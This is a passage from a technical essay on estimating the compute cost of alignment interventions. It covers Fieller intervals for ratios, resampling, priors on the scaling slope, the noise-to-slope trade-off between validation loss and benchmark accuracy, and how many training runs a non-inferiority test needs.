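Averaging multiples causes a different problem: it can show an effect where there is none. If the treated model is a point worse in one experiment and a point better in another, the multiples are 1.58 and 0.63. Their average is 1.11, which looks like an 11% tax. But the compute ratios are 0.63 and 1.58, which also average 1.11, and that looks like an 11% benefit. The average gap is zero, so the multiple should be 1. More repetitions don't fix this. If an intervention had no effect and many developers each repeated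 the worked example's experiment, their multiples would average about 1.23.

Relative potency, a measure used in biology, is closely related to the compute multiple. It compares a sample with a reference by how much of each produces the same response. *The first WHO reference panel for Infliximab anti-drug antibodies* (2025), a study of reference samples for blood tests, combines potency estimates with geometric means, which average the logarithms. It expresses their spread as 10^s − 1, where s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms. Using the worked example's standard error of 0.28 as s gives 91%.

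### Adding the error in the slope

The calculations so far have assumed that the slope is exactly 5. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls this the zero-variance method, because it divides by a measured number as if that number had no error. The method is common. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, looked at 65 papers that reported a ratio of program running times. Only three gave an uncertainty for the ratio, and two of those apparently ignored the error in the denominator.

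The five-model ladder gave a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.0 for the slope. A standard error of 1 with the normal multiplier gives almost the same interval, so the calculation below uses 1.

The statistician Fieller worked out the exact interval for a ratio of two normally distributed estimates. The idea is to test each possible answer in turn, without dividing. Write g for the gap, s for the slope and θ for a candidate value of the log multiple. If θ is the true value, then g − θs should be zero on average, and its variance is SE_g² + θ²SE_s² when the two errors are independent. The interval keeps every θ for which

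(g − θs)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_g² + θ²SE_s²)

For example, a multiple of 10 means θ = 1, so with a slope of 5 the predicted gap is 5 points. The observed gap is 4 points short of that, and the standard error of the shortfall is √(1.98 + 1), or 1.73 points. The shortfall is 2.3 standard errors, so the interval excludes a multiple of 10.

To find the limits directly, turn the condition into a quadratic equation and solve it:

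θ = [gs ± √(g²s² − (s² − 1.96²SE_s²)(g² − 1.96²SE_g²))] / (s² − 1.96²SE_s²)

θ = [5 ± √(25 + 21.16 × 6.60)] / 21.16 = −0.37 and 0.84

The multiple therefore lies between 0.43 and 7.0. Including slope error hardly moved the lower limit but raised the upper one from 5.6 to 7.0, because a high multiple requires a large loss on a benchmark whose score rises slowly, and the slope may well be below 5.

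This is the full interval for the worked example if the errors in the gap and the slope are independent, as they would be if the developer trained the ladder separately from the baseline model. If the baseline is also the top model in the ladder, a lucky run raises both the gap and the slope. For five evenly spaced models with equal noise, the correlation between the two errors is about 0.45, and Fieller's formula with this correlation included gives an interval of roughly 0.36 to 4.9. The calculations below assume independent errors.

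### When no multiple can be excluded

On a flatter benchmark, with a slope of 2 and a standard error of 1.2 on that slope, the same one-point gap gives a point estimate of 10^(1/2), or 3.2. An absurdly large multiple, such as a million (θ = 6), would predict a gap of 12 points. The observed gap is 11 points short of that, but the error in the slope is also multiplied by six, so the standard error is √(1.98 + 36 × 1.44), or 7.3 points. The shortfall is only 1.5 standard errors, so the data don't exclude a multiple of a million.

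They don't exclude anything else either. The larger θ gets, the less the gap matters, and the number of standard errors approaches s / SE_s, which here is 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. Since 1.67 is below 1.96, no multiple is too large. The interval has two finite ends only if the slope is itself significantly different from zero:

|s| / SE_s > 1.96

If the slope fails this test and (g / SE_g)² + (s / SE_s)² is at most 1.96², or 3.84, the data exclude no multiple. Here the sum is 3.3, so every value is possible. With a gap of 4 points on the same flat benchmark, the sum would be 10.9, and the data would exclude multiples from almost zero up to 3.2. A developer willing to assume a positive slope could then say that the multiple is at least 3.2, but could not give an upper limit.

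von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the three outcomes with a drawing. Put the slope on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the measured point to represent the error in both. Every line through the origin has a steepness equal to one possible log multiple, and the interval contains all the lines that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, these lines form an ordinary wedge. If it crosses the axis, the wedge includes vertical lines, which are infinitely steep. If the ellipse covers the origin, every line touches it.

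An unbounded interval is a correct description of dividing by a number that might be zero, though people who see one for the first time tend to think the method has failed. Pharmacologists had the same problem when estimating doses from a response line. Irwin, in *On the calculation of the error of biological assays*, gives limits for the logarithm of the dose that contain the same quantity as Fieller's formula, the squared slope minus a multiple of its variance, and illustrates them for a slope significantly above zero. A benchmark slope can easily be near zero, but a program's average running time is not, so the condition that the denominator be clearly different from zero hardly matters for running times. Kalibera and Jones saw it fail only with two repetitions.

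Some decisions don't require dividing the gap by the slope. Health economists have the same difficulty with the extra cost of a treatment per extra year of life. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how attention in that field has shifted to the net benefit, which fixes a price per year in advance and subtracts the cost from the value of the benefit. A developer could likewise fix a compute multiple of 2 and calculate the gap minus 0.30 times the slope, since log₁₀ 2 is 0.30. In the worked example this is −0.5 points, with an interval of −3.3 to 2.3. The interval includes zero, so the true multiple could be above or below 2. On the flat benchmark the interval is −2.4 to 3.2, which is also finite. However, this method only tests whether the multiple is above or below 2 and doesn't estimate its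 size.

### What the delta method hides

With independent errors in the gap and the slope, the delta method gives

standard error of θ = √(SE_g² / s² + g²SE_s² / s⁴)

The slope's error contributes in proportion to the estimated gap. Its contribution is almost zero when the gap is one point, and would be exactly zero if the gap were zero, however badly the developer had measured the slope. But the true gap could be nearly 4 points, in which case the slope would matter a great deal. The table compares the two methods for a one-point gap.

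| Slope | Standard error of the slope | Delta method | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 to 5.6 | 0.45 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.44 to 5.7 | 0.43 to 7.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.42 to 5.9 | 0.35 to 31 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.10 to 100 | every multiple |

In the third row, the slope is still significantly different from zero, but the delta method gives an upper limit about a fifth of Fieller's. The last row does not measure the compute multiple at all, although it looks like a very imprecise measurement.

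The delta method always produces a bounded interval, and Franz cites a theorem that any such method can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In Franz's example from a real biology experiment, the denominator was only just significant, and Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method Franz tried gave one below 10. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) reports simulations in which the delta method's intervals contained the true ratio much less often than they should when the denominator was close to zero. In some cases, it took more than 100,000 observations to get reasonably close to the intended rate.

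*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) compared the delta method with Fieller's in simulations with 20 to 2,000 observations. Fieller's method seemed more accurate for some small samples, but the others did about as well, especially after a correction for bias. The paper recommends the corrected delta method because it is easier to implement and explain. By Franz's rule of thumb, the delta method is safe at the 95% level if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. That ratio is 0.2 in the worked example, which meets the condition, and 0.6 for the flat benchmark, which does not.

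I'd still

 use Fieller's formula in both cases. It takes one more line of arithmetic, and even where the rule allows the delta method, the upper limit comes out at 5.7 instead of 7.0. The upper limit is usually the number that decides whether a developer can afford the intervention.

### Resampling everything together

Formulas become awkward when questions come in groups, the baseline model is part of the ladder, or the fitted curve isn't a straight line. Resampling can handle these cases, as long as each simulated repetition of the experiment varies everything that a real repetition would.

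Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, show that leaving out one source of error can make a result look more certain than it is. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different seeds, and developed a method that resamples seeds and test items together. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the second lowered their measure of bias by 0.064 more than the first. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which made the difference look very solid, and resampling only the test items gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.13, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

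For a compute multiple, the ladder has to be part of the resampling too. The steps are:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement, in whole groups if they come in groups. Use the same draw for every model that answered those questions, including the ladder models.
2. Draw training runs with replacement, separately for each recipe. If the two recipes share seeds, draw seeds instead and take both runs for each seed.
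3. Draw runs at each compute level of the ladder in the same way. If a run belongs to both the ladder and the comparison, use the same draw in both places.
4. Calculate the gap, refit the curve and read off the slope. Store the gap and the slope as a pair, without dividing.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. For each candidate θ, calculate g − θs from the real data and from every stored pair. Keep θ if the real value is no further from zero than the 95th percentile of the distances between the simulated values and the real one.
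7. Convert the values of θ that remain into multiples.

Step 6 is Fieller's test with simulated errors in place of the normal distribution, following a construction by von Luxburg and Franz. They reject the more obvious approach of calculating the ratio in each draw and taking the middle 95%, because it always gives a finite interval. Kalibera and Jones use that approach for running times, where the denominator is well away from zero.

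Steps 2 and 3 need several runs to draw from. The worked example has one run of each recipe, and redrawing a single run always returns the same run, so training-run noise would disappear from the result. Three runs are not much better, since resampling them makes the standard error about 18% too small on average in variance terms,

 because the simulated variance is only two thirds of what it should be. With so few runs, the developer should keep the runs it has and add a random number to each model's score in every repetition. In the worked example these numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure that excludes benchmark noise, since step 1 already supplies that. The same goes for a ladder with one run per level.

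A developer can't complete step 2 if it compares its treated runs with someone else's single published model and has no estimate of the variation between runs. Sellam and colleagues suggest treating such a baseline as fixed and interpreting the result conservatively. The interval then describes the gap to that particular model, not to the recipe behind it.

### Draws with a flat or negative slope

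On the flat benchmark, about 5% of the draws would have a slope of zero or less, and dividing by these slopes gives meaningless results. A one-point loss corresponds to a multiple of 10¹⁰⁰ with a slope of 0.01 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with a slope of −0.01, although the two draws are almost identical. Opposite results can also give the same θ, as with a point lost on a rising benchmark and a point gained on a falling one.

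Discarding these draws because more compute shouldn't make a model worse would make the interval too narrow. For the flat benchmark, the middle 95% of the remaining ratios would give a multiple between about 0.05 and 300,000. That interval is too wide to be useful for planning, but it still excludes a multiple of a million, which is consistent with the data.

Discarding draws with negative slopes also makes a benchmark look steeper than it is, and the effect grows as the benchmark gets flatter. With a slope of 1 and a standard error of 1.2, the developer would discard 20% of the draws, and the rest would have an average slope of 1.4. This lowers the estimated tax most on the benchmarks that measure it worst. Replacing negative slopes with a small positive number is no better, because the upper limit then depends on the number chosen.

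The procedure above keeps every draw, and a negative slope causes no trouble because step 6 never divides. Bang and Zhao (2026), in *Meta‐Analysis of Cost‐Effectiveness*, also keep every draw, but they plot each pair as a point and sort the ratios by direction around the origin, so that a ratio of −1,000 comes next to one of 9,999. If the points surround the origin, Bang and Zhao still calculate limits but warn that the result generally isn't informative enough for a decision. Plotting the pairs is useful with either method because it shows whether the slope is the problem.

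Leaving out whole benchmarks after seeing their intervals has a similar effect. Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the reported intervals can contain the true ratio far less than 95% of the time.

### Putting a prior on the slope

The belief that more compute helps may well be right, and a Bayesian analysis is the proper way to use it. The developer writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the slope based on everything known before the experiment, and combines it with the ladder's results. This gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true multiple with 95% probability if the prior and the rest of the model are right.

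If similar benchmarks have had slopes of around 5, the developer might choose a normal prior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The flat benchmark's ladder gave a slope of 2, with a standard error of 1.2. Weighting the prior and the ladder's estimate by the inverse of their variances gives a slope of 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.77, about 4.9 standard deviations above zero. With no prior preference about the gap, the 95% credible interval for the multiple is about 0.32 to 13, whereas Fieller's interval excluded no values.

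The new precision comes from the prior. If the developer had centred it on 3 instead of 5, with the same standard deviation, the same experiment would give an interval of about 0.17 to 85, and the upper limit would differ by a factor of more than six. A prior that only required the slope to be positive would assume less, but it would still allow slopes very close to zero and therefore very large multiples. To get a useful upper limit, the developer has to assume that the slope is probably not small.

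Derumigny and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using priors. They construct finite intervals for a ratio with guaranteed coverage at a given sample size, but only by assuming a known positive lower bound on the denominator and limits on how variable the data are. Even then, the guarantee holds only up to a confidence level that depends on the sample size. They acknowledge that practitioners may not know the lower bound.

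Evidence for a prior on the slope is hard to find, because slopes from other developers' ladders may not apply. A developer's own ladders for earlier versions of the same recipe are a better source, especially if they used the same questions and scoring. The developer should choose the prior before seeing the treated model's score, and report the multiple under at least one prior that is more pessimistic, alongside Fieller's interval.

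## Choosing a measure that can detect a small cost

A prior narrows the interval for a compute multiple by assuming something about the slope. A developer can also narrow it by measuring something other than benchmark accuracy. When the cost is small and the developer knows the slope well, nearly all the error in the multiple comes from the gap:

standard error of log₁₀(compute multiple) ≈ standard error of the gap / local slope

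The best measure is therefore the one with the lowest ratio of noise to slope, which may not be the least noisy one. The measure's units cancel in this ratio, so we can use it to compare an exam score with a validation loss. The table makes this comparison for one run of each recipe.

| Measure | Standard error of the gap | Local slope per tenfold compute | Noise divided by slope | 95% interval: multiply or divide by |
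|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.41 points | 5 points | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Worked example, unlimited questions and answers | 0.99 points | 5 points | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Hypothetical noisy, steep benchmark | 2.0 points | 15 points | 0.13 | 1.8 |
| Hypothetical quiet, flat benchmark | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| Validation loss (calculated below) | 0.0051 nats | 0.35 nats | 0.015 | 1.07 |

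The quiet benchmark has the smallest error in points of any benchmark in the table, and it gives the widest interval.

Averaging several benchmarks can make a small cost harder to detect for the same reason. If the developer averaged the worked example's benchmark with one that had a slope of 1 and a standard error of 3 points, the average would have a slope of 3 and a standard error of 1.66. Noise divided by slope would be 0.55, twice as high as for the first benchmark alone. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each benchmark is its slope divided by its variance, which would give the second benchmark about 4% of the first one's weight.

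### The calculation for validation loss

Take a baseline model with a loss of 3.0 nats, on a curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Near this model, the loss falls by

local slope = 0.05 × ln 10 × 3.0 ≈ 0.35 nats per tenfold compute

Sengupta's small models, with a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between runs, imply a standard error of 0.0051 nats for the gap between single runs of the two recipes. This gives

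standard error of log₁₀(compute multiple) = 0.0051 / 0.35 ≈ 0.015

95% margin = 10^(1.96 × 0.015) ≈ 1.07

So a single pair of runs gives the multiple to within about 7% in either direction. To get the same precision in the worked example, the developer would need about 180 runs of each recipe, even if the benchmark had unlimited questions.

The slope is also much easier to measure. If five ladder models spanned a hundredfold range of compute and scattered around the line by 0.0036 nats, the slope would be about 150 standard errors from zero, compared with eight for the benchmark ladder. Both ends of the interval would then always be finite. The main uncertainty about the slope would come from the shape of the curve.

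The 7% margin depends on both the noise and the slope of the loss curve. Sengupta's noise estimate is uncertain, and the true margin for models like those could be between 5% and 10%. Loss curves also flatten as they approach their floor, which widens the margin. At the largest baseline of Karypis and colleagues, the slope is 0.22 nats and the same noise gives a margin of 11%. On the earlier example curve with a floor of 1.8 nats, a model with a loss of 2.20 would have a margin of 15%. The margin probably grows with scale unless large models vary less between runs than small ones.

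Held-out text is also a finite sample, but it contains so many tokens that sampling error hardly matters. If the difference between the two models' losses had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats from token to token, a million independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.0003 nats. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the developer should group them by document, as with questions about one passage.

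### Reflection's 5% threshold

Reflection works at about this level of precision. In the November 2026 Beam report, it treats changes in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise, which it attributes to training seeds and sampling, and describes larger changes in either direction as statistically significant.

On the curve above, a 5% change in compute moves the loss by 0.0073 nats, which is 1.4 standard errors for a single pair of runs. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 15% of the time. For 5% to be the edge of a 95% interval, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 0.0026 nats. Reflection's runs may well vary that little, since most of its models are far larger than Sengupta's. But the report doesn't explain how Reflection arrived at the threshold, and it omits the number of repeated runs, the standard deviation between them and the confidence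 level. It also gives one threshold for all model sizes and validation sets, although the noise and the slope probably vary with both.

The threshold is only part of the test. Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves compute efficiency across the sizes on the ladder and doesn't harm training stability or downstream evaluations. Requiring agreement across sizes guards against gains that are due to chance. With the noise assumed here, chance would produce a gain of more than 5% at one size about 7.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would do so at three sizes at once only about once in 2,300 experiments. But an error in the baseline curve would affect all three sizes, so the real protection is weaker.

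A 5% threshold makes sense for choosing improvements, because a developer loses little by ignoring a very small gain. It works less well for an alignment tax. If a developer adopted five interventions that each had a multiple of 1.04, and dismissed each 1.04 as noise, the combined multiple would be about 1.22.

Reflection also found that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little signal. This is a reason for caution about the calculation above, because Sengupta's models were a tenth of that size. Their results had very little noise, but a small model can apparently give a precise answer that doesn't predict what happens in a larger one. Reflection doesn't explain why the small models were uninformative. If the effects of a change differ with model size, lower noise would not help.

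### Signal and noise in 30 benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues tested a similar criterion in a study of 30 benchmarks. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of the scores of a run's last checkpoints / average score

The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the average score cancels out when the signal is divided by the noise. A test of whether this ratio predicts how often a small experiment leads to the right decision used models trained on 25 different pretraining datasets, with 60 million to a billion parameters. A decision between two datasets counts as right if the small models trained on them rank in the same order as the billion-parameter models.

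Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to correct decisions more often, with an R² of 0.626. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. For example, scores on HellaSwag vary little between checkpoints, but they also differ little between models.

Heineman and colleagues measure signal across models that differ in their training data but hardly at all in compute, so their signal is not the local slope. A benchmark could separate good datasets from bad ones even if its scores rise slowly with compute. A developer estimating a compute multiple should therefore use the slope from its own ladder. The study is still good evidence against choosing a benchmark for its low noise alone.

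They also tried three ways of improving the ratio. The most effective was to replace right-or-wrong marking with a continuous score called bits per byte. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual score. The last two columns show how often models with 150 million parameters led to the right decision.

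| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Right decisions, usual score | Right decisions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
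| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average score on all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

With the usual scores, the two mathematics benchmarks were no better than chance, probably because models this small solve hardly any of the problems. The continuous score can show that a model is getting closer to the right answer before it can solve the problem.

If a continuous score reduced the error in the worked example by the same factor as in the last row, the 95% interval would shrink from a factor of 3.6 either way to a factor of 1.5. That is probably too optimistic, because the study's noise estimate covers only variation between checkpoints, not question noise or differences between seeds. On 73% of the benchmarks, the continuous score reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score, but on SQuAD, a reading test, it raised the error from 7.6% to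 27.8%.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints had a smaller effect. The share of right decisions based on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most of the individual benchmarks listed, the share changed by less than a point, and for a few it fell slightly. Averaging helped more with fitting scaling curves, where it reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. It requires no extra training, so a developer might as well do it for the ladder.

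The third method was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved the share of correct decisions by 2.6%, and keeping six topics from AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, improved it by 5%. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But the evidence for a link is weak, because MMLU has 57 subjects and an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance.

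For measuring an alignment tax, dropping subjects is the riskiest of the three methods, since the developer might drop the one that the intervention harms. The developer should at least choose which subjects to drop using only baseline models, before seeing any of the treated model's scores.

### What loss can miss

Validation loss has a far lower ratio of noise to slope than any benchmark, but a low ratio doesn't show that the measure responds to the right thing. Patel (2026) points out that two models with nearly identical loss can behave very differently on a particular task.

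One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose 2% of the held-out tokens are mathematics, and an intervention raises the loss on those tokens by 0.1 nats without affecting the rest. The average rises by only 0.002 nats, which corresponds to a multiple of 1.01 and is well within the 7% margin. On the mathematics alone, with the same slope of 0.35, the multiple would be about 1.9. A developer can detect this by measuring loss separately on each kind of text. Reflection fits a separate curve for each of its validation sets, and Shilov and colleagues used separate measurements to see how much more harm their intervention did in subjects close to biology.

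Loss can also exaggerate a cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An alignment intervention could have a milder effect of this kind. A model trained never to write weapon-making instructions would assign a low probability to held-out text that contains them, even if it understood them. Larsen and colleagues also mention changes to the training objective and the tokenizer. Models with different tokenizers can be compared by loss per byte but not by loss per token.

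Continuous benchmark scores have some of the same problems. An intervention that made a model explain itself before answering would lower the probability of a short reference answer without making the model less likely to reach that answer eventually. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option, which bits per byte doesn't measure.

### The dispute over post-training

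The more serious objection is that developers measure loss at the end of pretraining, and much of a modern model's ability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. This became a public dispute in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity (the exponential of the loss) as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that the other methods used to build AI models mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

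Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 in OpenAI's units, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

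*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. If that's right, post-training accounts for up to 22 points on the index, while GPT-4.5's better pretraining came with a gain of 10. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Open-weight models provide similar evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the capabilities index of 19 reasoning models, released over 18 months, to their release dates and the perplexity of their base models. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. The release date stands in for everything that changed over the period, so the fit can't show how much of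 the rise came from post-training. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

All of this evidence comes from comparing models with different post-training. Measuring an alignment tax means comparing two recipes that normally differ only in the intervention, so most of the shift cancels out. For pretraining interventions, the remaining risk is that the treated model matches the baseline's loss but learns less from reinforcement learning. The developer can check this only by giving both models the same post-training and then testing them.

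Pretraining loss cannot detect damage from an intervention applied after pretraining, because both recipes start from the same base model. The compute multiple inferred from that loss is exactly 1 however much damage the intervention does.

### Reporting loss and task results together

A developer testing a pretraining intervention can still use loss to find out whether there is a cost, and report task measures alongside it with their wide intervals. In the worked example, suppose the treated model's loss were 0.015 nats higher than the baseline's. On the curve above, the two results would be:

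| Measure | Compute multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.18 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.58 | 0.43 to 7.0 |

The loss shows a real cost that the benchmark alone could not have shown. The benchmark result is consistent with the same small cost, but also with a much larger one for the skill it tests. Someone who cares mainly about that skill still has to use the second row for planning.

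Combining the two rows into one weighted average would be a mistake. Weighting by precision would give the loss more than 350 times the weight of the benchmark, so the average would almost equal the loss estimate while appearing to cover both measures. If the two intervals didn't overlap, that would suggest that the intervention harms the skill in a way that loss doesn't capture.

Even if an intervention does not measurably raise the loss, the developer still has to check the abilities that the intervention seems most likely to harm. A rule like Reflection's, that a change must not hurt downstream evaluations, can catch only harms large enough for those evaluations to detect. If an intervention had a true multiple of 2, a test for a significant drop on the worked example's benchmark would miss the drop about four times out of five.

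## Deciding how many training runs to make

The worked example's one pair of runs and 1,000 questions aren't enough to distinguish an intervention that wastes no training compute from one that wastes most of it. How much larger the experiment has to be depends on the decision. A developer budgeting for a planned model may need to know the compute multiple to within, say, 10%. If the developer only has to accept or reject an intervention, it can test whether the multiple is below the highest one it would tolerate, which often takes far fewer runs.

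### Testing against a limit

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the cost is at or above a limit, and the developer has to produce evidence against this. A small, noisy experiment therefore makes it harder to claim a low cost.

If L is the highest acceptable compute multiple, the developer can run the test in points, using the earlier net-benefit calculation:

excess = gap − slope × log₁₀ L

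standard error of the excess = √(SE_gap² + (log₁₀ L)² × SE_slope²)

The intervention passes at the 5% level if the excess plus 1.645 standard errors is below zero. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. For a limit of 2, the worked example has an excess of −0.5 points and a standard error of 1.44, so the sum is about 1.9 and the intervention fails. It would pass only if the limit were above about 5.2.

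An equivalence test is stricter than a one-sided test because it requires the difference to be smaller than a margin m in both directions. This amounts to checking that a 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m. Singh recommends this test for compressed models, where any change in behaviour may be unwelcome. For an alignment tax, the one-sided test is usually enough, since few developers would object to an intervention that improved the score.

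Singh uses a margin of 2 points. That margin would allow a compute multiple of 2.5 at the worked example's slope, and a multiple of 100 at a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. It's therefore better to set the limit as a compute multiple and convert it to points.

Researchers also have to set the margin for calling two models equivalent before they see the result. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In a newer collection of 309 comparisons, 17% could be shown to be equivalent within 2 points and 6% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest had too few questions to support either conclusion.

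In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared two ways of applying weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Xin decided in advance that the smallest difference of practical importance was 0.002 bits per byte of held-out text. Over four pairs of runs, the newer method was better by an average of 0.0026 bits per byte, with a 95% interval of 0.0018 to 0.0034. Because the average is above the threshold but the lower end of the interval is below it, Xin calls the advantage consistent but does not call it large.

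### The run-count formula

Suppose each recipe has n runs with standard deviation σ, and the benchmark is so large that its own error doesn't matter. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a significant result, the estimate has to be z₁ standard errors away from the value under test. The estimate itself varies, so to get that result reliably the true value has to be a further z₂ standard errors away:

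Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

runs of each recipe = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided test. A z₂ of 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ.

Verma applies the formula to reinforcement learning with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² ≈ 98

runs of each recipe, or 99 with less rounding. A 3-point gain takes 44 and a 5-point gain takes 16. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

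The 99 is doubtful, though, because σ has to be the spread between training runs, and Verma's 5 points may be mostly answer noise.

Using the same seeds for both recipes multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their results. Xin reports seed noise of 0.0010 bits per byte, and a standard deviation of about 0.0007 for the gap between runs with the same seed. If the first figure describes single runs, the gap between unpaired runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so sharing seeds cut the number of runs needed to roughly a quarter. That is a much larger reduction than Sengupta's results suggested, though the estimate comes from only four pairs.

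For a non-inferiority test, Δ is the distance between the limit and the true penalty. The closer the true penalty is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that the penalty is below it. In the worked example, σ is 0.7 points and the questions add a variance of d/N. The table assumes a slope of exactly 5, a one-sided 5% test, 80% power, and that runs and questions contribute equally to the variance.

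| Limit on the multiple | Margin (points) | Needed if there is no cost | Needed if the true multiple is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.99 | 4 runs of each recipe, 3,100 questions | 5 runs, 4,900 questions |
| 2 | 1.51 | 6 runs, 5,500 questions | 10 runs, 10,100 questions |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 16 runs, 16,000 questions | 52 runs, 53,000 questions |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 78 runs, 79,000 questions | impossible |

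A developer that would accept a multiple of 2 could therefore get an answer from 12 runs in total, six of each recipe, if the true multiple is 1. Including a standard error of 1 in the slope raises the requirement from 6 runs of each recipe and 5,500 questions to 8 runs and 7,300 questions. The table also assumes σ is known from earlier work. With no earlier estimate and fewer than about ten runs of each recipe, using Student's t multipliers would add a run or two.

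Singh's own formula counts questions only, since a compressed model and its original are two particular models with no training runs to repeat. With d for the share of questions on which they disagree and m for the margin,

questions = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

With the worked example's 10% disagreement and a 2-point margin, this gives about 1,550 questions. Singh gives the power as 80%, which is right for a non-inferiority test of two equally good models. An equivalence test can fail in either direction, so its power with that many questions is only 60%. Reaching 80% power takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 2,140. On MMLU, at Singh's median disagreement, the requirement rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

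### Estimating the multiple to a given width

Precise estimates are much more expensive. With five runs of each recipe and 10,000 questions, the variance of the gap in the worked example is 0.196 from runs and 0.1 from questions:

standard error of the gap = √(0.196 + 0.1) ≈ 0.54 points

If the measured gap were still one point with five times the training and ten times the questions, the 95% interval for the multiple would run from about 0.97 to 2.6. That interval still includes 1, which would mean no difference in compute.

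A ±10% interval on the compute multiple requires measuring the benchmark gap to within ±0.21 points (5 × log₁₀ 1.1), which means a standard error of 0.106. If runs and questions each contribute half the variance, this takes about 176 runs of each recipe and 179,000 questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. With that many questions and the same disagreement rate, the interval would still extend a factor of 1.27 in either direction, even with unlimited runs.

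These figures are slightly pessimistic because they assume the benchmark's error stays the same however many models take the test, whereas the part that comes from random answers would average out over the runs. But the figures also leave out any error in the slope. With a log multiple of 0.20, a 20% error in the slope gives an error of 0.04, which is larger than the target of 0.021 for the whole log multiple. The developer would also need a much better ladder to estimate the slope.

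Since validation loss reaches that precision with a single pair of runs, benchmark accuracy is better kept for testing against a limit.

### Dividing a budget

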